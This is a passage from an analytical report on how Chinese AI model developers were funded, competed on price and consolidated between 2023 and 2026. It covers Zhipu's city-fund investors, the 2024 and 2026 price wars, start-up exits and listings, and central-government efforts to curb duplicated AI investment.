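|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 410 million yuan | Meituan, 300 million | 4% |
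| January 2024 | 609 million yuan | Capital Today, 255 million | None identified |
| August 2024 | 1,229 million yuan | Tencent, 200 million | 4% |
| November 2024 | 1,359 million yuan | Ant Group, 400 million | 18% |
| May 2025 | 4,377 million yuan | A Tianjin fund, 950 million | 82% |

These percentages are minimums, because the prospectus does not trace every investor's money to its origin. They also leave out the national pension reserve, which invested through a privately managed fund.

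The money in the last round came from Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Zhuhai. In Beijing, the city's AI fund invested alongside separate funds from Haidian and Daxing districts.

Local-government funds supplied nearly half of the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu raised before its listing. They held only about 18% of the shares because most bought when the price was high. Meituan paid about 17 yuan a share in 2023, while the cities paid about 61 yuan in the final round. The founders and the staff share schemes they control held 33%, far more than any single city.

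By the time most of the cities invested in Zhipu, it had a large customer base and several generations of models, so they were not creating another unproven developer. They may have been competing for a share of its business. In October 2024 Zhipu set up a subsidiary in Tianjin with registered capital of 950 million yuan. Two months later, a fund that got most of its money from a Tianjin district invested the same amount in the parent company. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in the other cities that invested.

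City funds that have the right to make a company buy back their shares have an interest in a quick listing, just as venture capitalists do. Zhipu gave its pre-listing investors such a right, which applied in certain circumstances. It ended the right in June 2025, shortly before applying to list in Hong Kong, but the right would have returned if the listing had failed.

Zhipu may not be typical. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university whose technology-transfer company helped found it in 2019 and still owned nearly 4% just before the listing. Baichuan and DeepSeek had no comparable start. Liu mentions that state-owned funds supported the leading start-ups in general.

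MiniMax, whose founder left SenseTime in 2021 to start it, also depended on outside money. Its revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025 was less than a third of its research spending, according to an analysis on the investment site Stockopedia. According to the same analysis, start-ups were turning to the stock market because private capital had become scarce and the government was directing its funding towards semiconductors and aerospace. Zhipu's last round is an exception, since cities were willing to put billions of yuan into a model developer.

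### Grants in Zhipu's accounts

Grants, unlike money from investment funds, come with no expectation of repayment. Zhipu's grants are hard to count from its accounts. The company records a grant for research it has not yet done as deferred income, then subtracts the grant from its research costs once it does the research. A grant that Zhipu receives and uses within the same year therefore does not appear in the year-end balance of deferred income.

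Zhipu, listed on the stock exchange as Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports its deferred income and research spending for two years in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 2,195 million yuan | 3,180 million yuan |
| Deferred income at year end | 34.8 million yuan | 180.1 million yuan |
| Deferred income as a share of research spending | 1.6% | 5.7% |

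Zhipu's deferred income balance grew by 145 million yuan in 2025, equal to 4.6% of its research spending. If the whole balance consists of grants, Zhipu received at least that much in new grants, and more if it also used up some grants during the year. The figure would be lower if part of the balance is unrelated to grants.

Even so, grants would have to be several times larger than the visible balance to pay for a major part of Zhipu's research. In 2024 the company spent 1,553 million yuan on compute for research alone. The largest voucher available in Beijing's development area, 20 million yuan a year, would have covered about 1.3% of that.

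Loans are another possible form of state support. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that Zhipu had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the end of 2025. State-controlled banks do most of China's lending, but Zhipu does not name its lenders. A bank might also have commercial reasons to lend to a company about to raise billions on the stock market.

### The case that private investors caused the surge

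Zhipu's fundraising in 2023 fits MERICS's finding that most Chinese developers rely mainly on private money. The timing also suggests private funding. Wang Xiaochuan was already preparing his company in mid-February, around the time Beijing's city government first promised to support a rival to ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee said in March that money and compute were arriving for his company. The Politburo did not call for attention to general AI until late April.

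So many companies moved at once because they feared missing out. Lee called the technology a revolution that nobody could risk missing. TMTPost describes investors hearing twenty pitches a day in early 2023. Investors that busy have little time to ask whether the country needs another model, and they can expect blame if a competitor backs the winner.

Some in the industry disagreed with this reasoning. In June 2023 Hou Zhenyu, a Baidu vice-president, said he did not think every company needed to build its own large model, and advised companies to act within their means. Baidu stood to benefit from this advice, because a company that gave up on its own model might become a customer for Baidu's.

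The United States produced a similar wave of models without city compute vouchers. Microsoft expanded its investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Elon Musk founded xAI that year. Amazon and Google invested in the start-up Anthropic while developing their own models, much as Alibaba backed five rivals. The brokerage CLSA counted more large language models in the United States than in China in 2023.

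The American wave makes it hard to argue that vouchers were necessary. They may still have made a difference in China, because start-ups there could raise far less from private investors than American ones could, and were losing a source of foreign money. According to figures MERICS cites, American investors took part in 17% of investment deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, but by 2023 the American government was preparing to restrict such deals.

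American developers also received government support. Federal grants had funded AI research for decades, and many states exempt data centres from sales tax. Chinese subsidies, unlike these measures, directly refunded the cost of training a model.

### What public support may have added

A subsidy can influence a private decision even when it covers little of the cost. It may lead a company that was almost ready to enter the market to do so, and it may persuade investors that the government approves of the industry. Chinese investors had good reason to care about approval after the government's crackdown on internet companies between 2020 and 2022, which erased much of those companies' market value.

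Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, explains the relationship between the state and AI companies with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state plans the energy supply, data centres and education that the companies need, then invites them to compete. On this view, adding up grants misses most of what the state does, because support such as the cost of training a start-up's engineers does not appear in the company's accounts.

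This argument fits Zhipu, whose founders and first models came out of publicly funded research, but it doesn't explain the timing of the surge as well. China had been educating AI researchers and building data centres for years before 2023, yet the number of new developers jumped only after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own models, and public investment probably allowed them to respond so quickly.

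Official approval can also bring customers. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a stock-market listing signals official as well as investor confidence in a Chinese AI start-up and can lead to government purchases. Its argument concerns a wave of listings in early 2026, mainly by chip companies, so it applies only loosely to investors choosing among unproven model developers in 2023.

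Public orders helped keep Zhipu going when it was a small company, before the surge, but they could not have paid for its part in the hundred model war. In 2022 public services provided 20 million yuan of its revenue, which was about a third of the total and equal to nearly a quarter of its research spending. One of its largest customers that year was a Beijing government agency that makes science policy. In 2023 revenue from public services halved while research spending grew sixfold.

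The effect of government approval on investors is harder to measure, because investors who trust the government's judgement and those who fear missing the next OpenAI may buy the same shares. One possible test is whether start-ups that won a city grant then found new private investors more easily than similar start-ups that narrowly missed one.

### Which developers each explanation fits

| Developers | Owners | Main source of money | Most likely reason for building a model |
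|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI, Peng Cheng Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Central and local government bodies | Public budgets | State research goals and rivalry with other laboratories |
| State telecoms companies | The central government, with some listed shares | Their own revenue | Commercial competition, later reinforced by official instructions |
| Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent | Mostly private shareholders | Their own revenue | Fear of losing customers to a rival |
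| DeepSeek | Its founder's investment business | High-Flyer's own funds | The founder's interest in research |
| Baichuan and Zhipu in 2023 | Founders, venture firms and technology companies | Private investment | The opportunity that ChatGPT had revealed |
| Small developers adapting existing models | Mostly private | Private money, with vouchers in some cities | New customers, with subsidies sometimes tipping the decision |

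The last row is the least certain, because small companies rarely publish accounts. It is also where vouchers could have made the most difference.

The state's share of the surge depends on whether one counts models or spending. Subsidies could have noticeably increased the number of models, but they had much less effect on total spending. Zhipu's research budget for 2024 alone equaled about 1,100 vouchers of 2 million yuan each.

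## Price cuts, exits and survivors from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 several of China's largest technology companies cut the price of using their models to almost nothing. Over the next year, two of the six leading start-ups stopped training the largest models. The other four continued at a loss, and by late 2026 companies from other industries had joined them.

### The price war of May 2024

Developers usually charge business customers for each token a model reads or writes. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek offered its V2 model for 1 yuan per million input tokens, and larger companies soon charged even less. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reported the changes in the table.

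| Date | Company | Change | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | ByteDance | First prices for its best model, Doubao Pro | 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Cuts of up to 97% on some Qwen models | Varied |
| 21 May, hours later | Baidu | Two lighter Ernie models free for business customers | Zero |
| 22 May | iFlytek | Cut for its Spark model | 21 yuan |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said its price was 99% below the industry average, which implies an average of about 80 yuan. Even after its own cut, iFlytek charged 26 times as much as ByteDance. Baidu gave away only its lighter models and still charged consumers 59.90 yuan a month for its best one.

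Such low prices were possible because most of the cost of a model comes before the first sale. Once a company has trained a model, each extra token costs it only some electricity and chip time. If several models do nearly the same job, sellers can undercut one another to win customers until the price is close to that running cost, which leaves little to repay the cost of training.

A company that spent 500 million yuan on training and earns 0.2 yuan per million tokens after running costs would have to sell 2.5 quadrillion tokens to recover the training cost. ByteDance was processing over 50 trillion tokens a day by December 2025, according to Caixin, so it could reach that total within 50 days. A start-up with 1% of ByteDance's traffic would need almost 14 years, and its model would be obsolete long before then.

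Large companies could also afford to earn nothing from their models. Alibaba and Baidu had other businesses to pay for training, and a customer who came for a cheap model might also rent servers from them. They gave up little income by cutting prices. Caixin puts the Chinese market for using models over the internet at 1.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, after more than fivefold growth in a year, so the whole market was worth only about 250 million yuan in the first half of 2024.

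Start-ups had only their investors' money to spend. Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2025, more than all companies combined earned from selling access to models. Zhipu earned slightly less from selling that access than it spent providing it.

### 01.AI and Baichuan step back

Caixin dates the first retreat to mid-2024, soon after the price cuts, when Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI abandoned foundation models for products aimed at industries such as gaming and legal services. TechNode reports a narrower decision in January 2025, when Lee announced that 01.AI would stop training trillion-parameter models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones. The company probably withdrew in stages.

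Lee has since attributed the change to DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026), he said only a few companies with practically unlimited resources could afford to build models from scratch. If Caixin's date is right, R1 came too late to have caused the first step, though it may have ended any thought of returning.

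01.AI now adapts other developers' models and sells them to businesses, along with software for managing data. About half of its business is outside China, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. The company had more than 1.5 billion yuan in orders by May 2026, aimed to make a profit that year and planned to list its shares in 2027, according to KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO*.

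Baichuan began cutting its spending on general models at the end of 2024 to focus on healthcare, according to Caixin. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, set out the new strategy in April 2025 in an open letter on the company's second anniversary. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presents the change as a way to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed, but here too the cuts had begun before the release of DeepSeek's R1.

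Wang said in January 2026 that Baichuan held 3 billion yuan in cash and might list its shares as early as 2027, according to TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Founder Signals Possible 2027 IPO* (2026). Zhipu had spent 3.18 billion yuan on research in 2025. At that rate, Baichuan's cash would have lasted less than a year, but a specialist in medical models could make it last much longer.

### How DeepSeek changed its rivals' choices

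DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 less than a month later. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, while the preview version of o1 cost $15, about 27 times as much.

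DeepSeek also made R1 an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, or weights. Any cloud company could run R1 for its own customers, so nobody could charge much more for it than the cost of renting the chips. Start-ups had already faced cheaper rivals in May 2024, but after R1's release, a company with a weaker model was competing with a better one that its customers could download for free.

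This helps make sense of Lee's explanation, which seems odd at first because DeepSeek's published training costs were so low. Those figures left out earlier research, which a rival would also have to pay for. The rival might still end up with a model less valuable than one it could download for free.

The four other start-ups tried to catch up. Most of the six went quiet for months, according to KrASIA's *China’s “AI tigers” return to the ring*, and by early July 2025 about 41% of their staff had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a Chinese careers site. Moonshot, which had planned to launch its Kimi K2 model in mid-2025, rushed out a stopgap, K1.5, on the same day as R1, but it drew little attention.

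R1's success also persuaded Chinese developers to publish their models. In 2023 many had boasted about how many parameters their models had but kept the parameters themselves secret. After R1, they routinely released the parameters with detailed technical reports, because programmers are usually the first to try a new model and can do so easily if they can download it.

Zhipu switched to a mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek also used. Such a model contains many sections and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

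Zhipu had been training this version of its GLM-4.5 model for about two months when Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. K2 was strong at coding, a field Zhipu had hoped to lead, and Zhipu rushed the final month of training to match it. An employee told KrASIA that the whole algorithm team watched Alibaba's release that same week, afraid of becoming "the punchline" if the gap was too big. By then, a start-up's ability to raise money depended heavily on how well its latest model performed.

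### Moonshot and StepFun

Moonshot had already lost the competition for consumers. Its Kimi chatbot fell from 36 million monthly users in November 2024 to 9.67 million in September 2025, according to Caixin. ByteDance's Doubao had 172 million by December. Moonshot responded by putting 80% of its effort into research on its underlying models.

This appealed to investors. The trillion-parameter K2 was popular with developers, and Moonshot's next two funding rounds raised more than $1.2 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In July 2026 the company launched Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers. According to Taboga, it was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, 100 times its annualized June revenue.

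StepFun specialises in multimodal models, which can handle images, video or sound as well as text, and supplies them to the phone makers Honor, OPPO and ZTE. It had released 29 models by the end of 2025, most of them multimodal. After it published Step-3 in July 2025, a Shanghai state investment company led a major funding round, and StepFun set an annual revenue target of 1 billion yuan. In February 2026 it was reportedly considering a Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $500 million.

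### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Zhipu, which now does business as Z.ai, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Shortly before the sale, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Zhipu was seeking $560 million at a $6.5 billion valuation. MiniMax raised HK$4.82 billion (about $615 million), according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. The table compares their results for the first six months of 2025 and 2026, using figures from MiniMax (2026) and, for Zhipu, Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

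| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $30 million | $117 million |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | $402 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | $139 million | $293 million |

Both companies' net losses fell while their adjusted losses grew. The adjusted figures are a better guide to the cost of competing. Before a listing, investors' preferred shares can count as a debt under accounting rules. If the company becomes more valuable, that debt grows and the company records a loss without paying out any money. According to Digital Today, MiniMax gave this as the reason its loss grew to $1.87 billion in 2025, on revenue of $79 million.

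In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, it earned 86.5% by selling access over the internet, much of it for writing software. According to Li (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*, the average price of that access roughly doubled in 2026, while the cost of processing each token fell by about 80%. Access sales went from a small loss to a gross margin of almost 25%.

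Zhipu grew even faster over the summer. Its annualized revenue in August 2026 was $1.6 billion, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That is about $133 million for the month, nearly as much as its revenue for the whole first half of the year. But its research costs in that half were more than twice its revenue, so one month of high revenue doesn't show that the business can cover its costs.

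Investors were willing to wait. Zhipu's shares rose from an offer price of HK$116.20 to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June, then fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August. In July the company sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan), more than three times the 8.4 billion yuan it had raised from private investors and city funds before its listing.

*MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (China Daily, 2026) reported in June that both companies had also begun preparing to list on the Chinese mainland, partly to pay for more compute and training. Chips remained scarce even for companies with money. When MiniMax presented its M4 model in December 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, scored it 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, 2026).

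### Kai-Fu Lee's three survivors

In March 2025 Lee predicted that China's AI industry would consolidate around three model developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. He had recently announced 01.AI's retreat, so he had an interest in believing that start-ups like his could not win.

He was right that ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek would remain strong. ByteDance led the Chinese market for model access in the first half of 2025, with a 37.5% share, and Alibaba came second. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, a model with more than a trillion parameters.

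But several others did at least as well. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model in the world until Moonshot's K3 overtook it, according to Taboga. In July 2026 Chinese models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Only one of these companies was on Lee's list.

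OpenRouter's ranking understates Alibaba and ByteDance because it leaves out what they sell through their own clouds. Even so, Lee's forecast had not come true by the end of 2026. It still could if Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot cannot keep raising money, since MiniMax's and Zhipu's adjusted losses are still growing.

### New entrants and another price war

The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, published in October 2026, reports that the games company miHoYo, the phone and car maker Xiaomi, and the food-delivery company Meituan are each building a large language model from scratch. It compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

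Meituan was Zhipu's largest investor in 2023. Chi and Xu report that in June 2026 it finished training its own model, LongCat-2.0, on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. In early December China Telecom released a 285-billion-parameter model it had trained on 8,192 Huawei chips.

Like Alibaba and Baidu in 2024, these newcomers can use income from their other businesses to fund their models. In late May 2026 Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99%, and DeepSeek also cut its prices. By mid-June Tencent had cut the price of one model by nearly 70%, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3 series and Alibaba was offering half off its latest model in a seasonal sale. ByteDance launched a smaller video model at half the price of the standard version. Analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) cited falling costs and small differences between the models.

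The strongest start-ups were less exposed this time. Zhipu raised its average price during the same months, and Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens, about twice the price of GLM-5.2. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told investors that he expects the price of any given level of ability to keep falling, but thinks a model that can do something new will still command a higher price, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). A start-up can therefore escape a price war while its model is ahead, which gives it a strong reason to release the next one quickly.

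### What consolidated and what did not

The number of filed models kept rising throughout the shake-out. Beijing had 259 by 23 July 2026 and Shanghai had 169 by the end of June, according to Global Times. Together they had 428, compared with 302 nationwide at the end of 2024. Beijing's total includes models for particular industries and models that run on phones.

The filing totals show that companies kept launching new products even as 01.AI and Baichuan gave up on general models. The totals are a poor measure of how many models people still use, because a developer that loses its customers may not withdraw its filing.

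Work on leading models is more concentrated. The China Academy of Urban Planning and Design counted 169 landmark models worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026, of which 60 were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role* (2026). Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, produced 27 and Beijing produced 24, together 85% of the Chinese total, though several companies in each city may have contributed.

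Competing at this level has also become more expensive. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that developers that built models with billions of parameters in 2023 and 2024 were moving to more than a trillion by June 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as Tsinghua's GLM-130B had in 2022, although its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of them at a time.

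At least a dozen Chinese companies were still training large general models in 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, China Telecom, four of the six start-ups and the three entrants from other industries. That is far fewer than the scores of developers that announced models in 2023, but the number has probably not fallen much since 01.AI and Baichuan left. "Consolidation" is therefore a fair description of leading foundation models only between 2023 and early 2025, and the word has never fit filed products.

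### How far behind the best American models

When K3 came out, it ranked third in the world on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that K3 cost about a third as much to use as Fable 5. The saving was smaller in practice because K3 writes longer answers. According to Taboga, running the full set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. K3 was also less than half as fast as either of those models.

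*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka takes its score on the day its parameters became public, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Parameters public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
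| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the scale Raschka used, compared with 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323.

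Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and gets a similar result, a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Both estimates compare only models that the public can use, and American companies may have had better private ones. The lag may also be longer for some abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous kinds of hacking, though Axios notes that K3 appeared only ten weeks later.

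Part of this progress may come from copying. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, can be much cheaper than developing the same improvements independently. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

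Taboga doubts that distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, could on its own produce a model that is good at long tasks. If the copy has a 1% chance of straying from the original's path at each step, it has a 63% chance of straying at least once in 100 steps. The original has learned to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy has seen few examples of how to do so. Distillation could therefore improve a model's test scores more than its usefulness.

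### What decided who survived

Technical results explain better than low prices or public popularity why Baichuan withdrew and Moonshot did not. Moonshot and Zhipu both released models in mid-2025 that ranked near the top of the open-weight field, while Baichuan and 01.AI released nothing comparable. Low prices put pressure on every start-up, including those that survived. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion after losing almost three-quarters of its chatbot's users.

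But good results mattered largely because they attracted the capital that start-ups needed to produce the next ones. K3's launch changed the ranking, and over the next two trading days Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%. Alibaba's fell by less than 1% and Tencent's by just over 1%, though both companies also develop competing models.

Taboga suggests that investors saw K3 as a threat to companies that sell little besides models. Alibaba and Tencent can profit from a good model through their other businesses, even if it isn't the best. The launch coincided with a sell-off in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so K3 may not account for the whole fall, and comparing companies is more informative than the size of any one drop.

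Technical results and capital probably determined which companies lasted once the price war had made it impossible to survive on sales alone. The Chinese government had less influence on the two exits. Lee blamed the economics of training, and Baichuan wanted a business that larger rivals would not take from it. The central government was beginning to warn against disorderly competition, but neither company left because of an official order, as far as anyone has reported.

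American policy limited all the developers' supply of chips, but it may also have helped them find customers. Chang reported that in June 2026, after new American export controls, Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its Mythos and Fable models, which gave foreign companies a reason to consider a Chinese model they could run themselves.

### Did cities keep weak developers alive?

Zhipu is the best candidate for a company that survived because of public money. Local-government funds put about 3.6 billion yuan into its last round before listing, when its adjusted loss was more than nine times its revenue. That was enough to cover about a year of losses at that rate. The round closed in May 2025, eight months before the listing, so public money may well have kept Zhipu in business through the worst period after DeepSeek released R1.

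Zhipu was weak financially but not technically, as GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.2 later showed. If the cities rescued it, they rescued one of the strongest developers in the country. They paid about 61 yuan a share, and at the end of August 2026 the shares traded at about 1,040 yuan, so on paper their stake was worth about 17 times what they paid.

StepFun is harder to judge. Shanghai's state investors put money in after Step-3 had done well among multimodal models, but StepFun has had less success with general models than Moonshot or Zhipu. A private investor might have invested too, since StepFun already had phone makers as customers.

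Beijing's city government had offered AI developers support since 2023, but this did not keep 01.AI or Baichuan, both based there, in the competition. If cities are keeping weak developers in business, these are more likely to be among the hundreds of companies that have filed small products with regulators, because vouchers matter more to them. To find out whether such support delays failure, researchers would need to know how many subsidised products still have paying users after the subsidy ends.

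## The central government's attempts to stop duplication

From 2024 the central government tried to stop local governments from duplicating each other's AI projects. It limited their subsidies, restricted new data centres and began linking existing ones into a national network. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, led much of this work. But over the same period the central government told every province to promote AI.

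| Date | Measure | Who must obey | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Fair competition review rules | Public bodies that draft economic policy | A summons from regulators, or disciplinary action in serious cases |
| March 2025 | NDRC checks on new data centres | Local governments planning to build | Rejection of the project |
| July 2025 | Xi Jinping's question about AI projects | Nobody in law | None stated |
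| 1 August 2025 | NDRC pledge of national standards for attracting investment | Nobody until the standards appear | None stated |
| 26 August 2025 | "AI+" policy | All provincial governments and central ministries | None stated |
| 29 August 2025 | NDRC statement against disorderly AI competition | Nobody in law | None stated |

### What the subsidy rules forbid

The State Council's regulations on fair competition review, *公平竞争审查条例* (2024), took effect on 1 August 2024. A public body drafting a policy that affects businesses must first check whether the policy would distort competition. The policy may not give tax breaks or selective subsidies to particular companies ("specific operators") unless a law or the State Council allows it.

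The national market regulator added detailed rules, *公平竞争审查条例实施办法* (2025), the following April. Under these rules, a city may not handpick the companies it subsidises, or pay outside companies on condition that they move their registration or pay their taxes there. Fair competition review also applies to contracts with a single company, which could include investment agreements, according to the law firm Fangda Partners.

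However, a company does not count as "specific" if the government chose it using fair and objective conditions that others could also meet. A compute voucher open to every company that meets published conditions is therefore probably legal, even if forty other cities offer the same one. The rules address unequal treatment of companies, not duplication between cities. They could make duplication worse, because a mayor who can't pay an existing developer to move may subsidise a new one instead.

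A government can also keep a policy that restricts competition if the policy serves national security or promotes scientific progress, but it must show that no alternative would harm competition less and set a time limit on the policy. AI subsidies easily fit the science exception. Huld warned in *China Issues New Fair Competition Review Regulations* that the exemptions could give local governments a pretext for discriminatory policies.

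Enforcement is mild. A city's own market regulator reviews the city government's planned policies. Anyone may report a violation, and regulators normally have 60 days to investigate. If the offending body ignores an order to correct its policy, regulators one level up may summon its head for a talk. Officials face disciplinary action only if the harm is serious. Local governments must also include this work in their evaluations of administration and the business climate, but the regulations do not specify its weight.

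### Restrictions on new data centres

In early 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide review of data centres, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The NDRC tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the review said the NDRC wanted each project to have an agreement with a buyer and a minimum rate of use. The review was the strictest of the measures because it could stop a duplicate project before anyone bought the chips.

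Only three months earlier, the central government had made such projects easier to finance. In December 2024 it allowed local governments to use special bonds as capital for computing facilities, according to *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (盛, 汪 and 龙, 2026). Capital is the part of a project's cost that its sponsors must put up themselves before banks lend the rest. The same government document raised the limit on using bonds this way from 25% to 30%.

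Reuters found over 100 cancelled data-centre projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. That is about six times the earlier rate, but state investment in these centres grew tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so there were probably many more projects to cancel. Most of those 18 months also came before the NDRC's March deadline, and Reuters linked the cancellations to local governments' doubts about making a return.

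Governments invested another 12.4 billion yuan between January and late July 2025, mostly in the far-western region of Xinjiang, so spending continued at close to the pace of 2024.

### Xi's question and the campaign against involution

On 14 and 15 July 2025 the Party leadership held a conference on urban development in Beijing. Xi complained that new projects always involved the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*. People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, printed the question on its front page on 17 July. Xinhua's official summary two days earlier, *Xi addresses Central Urban Work Conference, listing priorities for urban development* (2025), left out the question and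 called for "vibrant cities powered by innovation".

Xi's question carried no penalty, but ambitious officials had reason to heed it, since compliance with central policy has helped city leaders' careers since 2013. However, Xi did not say which provinces should stop, so any governor could assume that he meant the others. A governor who gave up AI while others continued would leave the industry to rival provinces.

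The remark became part of a wider campaign against involution (内卷), the Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone spends more and hardly anyone gains. Policymakers worried most about industries such as electric vehicles, which were using less than half of their production capacity. Provinces had also planned a surplus of energy storage, with 26 of them setting 2025 targets that added up to more than twice the national target.

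On 1 August the NDRC promised to curb wasteful investment and set a national standard listing what local governments may and may not do to attract companies. Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out ‘Involution’ and Unfair Competition* (2025) reports that the NDRC also planned to revise the Price Law to deal with predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out rivals.

A pricing law is hard to apply to AI models because running one costs so little that even a very low price may cover the cost. The campaign did not prevent the price cuts of mid-2026.

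### "AI+" and the promise of more vouchers

Six weeks after Xi's question, the State Council (2025) published its "AI+" policy, addressed to every provincial government. The council called for the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It aimed for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also called for more public funding of AI and better risk management of state investments.

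These targets concern the use of AI, so a province could meet them with models and chips from elsewhere. They give officials less reason to duplicate than a target for the size of the local AI industry would, like the one Beijing set in 2023. But the State Council told all provinces to adapt the policy to local conditions and left the NDRC to coordinate. It did not assign provinces different roles or excuse any of them.

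Three days later, an NDRC official, Zhang Kailin, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", Fortune reported. Zhang wanted provinces to build on their own strengths but did not say which part of the AI industry had too much investment or announce any penalty.

At the same briefing, the NDRC said it would continue to issue vouchers for computing power and try out consumer subsidies for AI products, according to Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI*. The two promises are compatible if the vouchers bring customers to idle data centres. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) later recommended vouchers for that purpose and argued that governments should subsidise users rather than builders. But a voucher that companies can spend only on local compute gives a city another reason to have its own data centre.

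### A network to resell idle capacity

The central government also tried to make better use of what local governments had already built. Its "East Data, West Computing" project, begun in 2022, encourages data centres in the west, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east. It covers eight hub regions and ten data-centre clusters. The national computing network should eventually connect these and other centres so that their owners can sell spare capacity.

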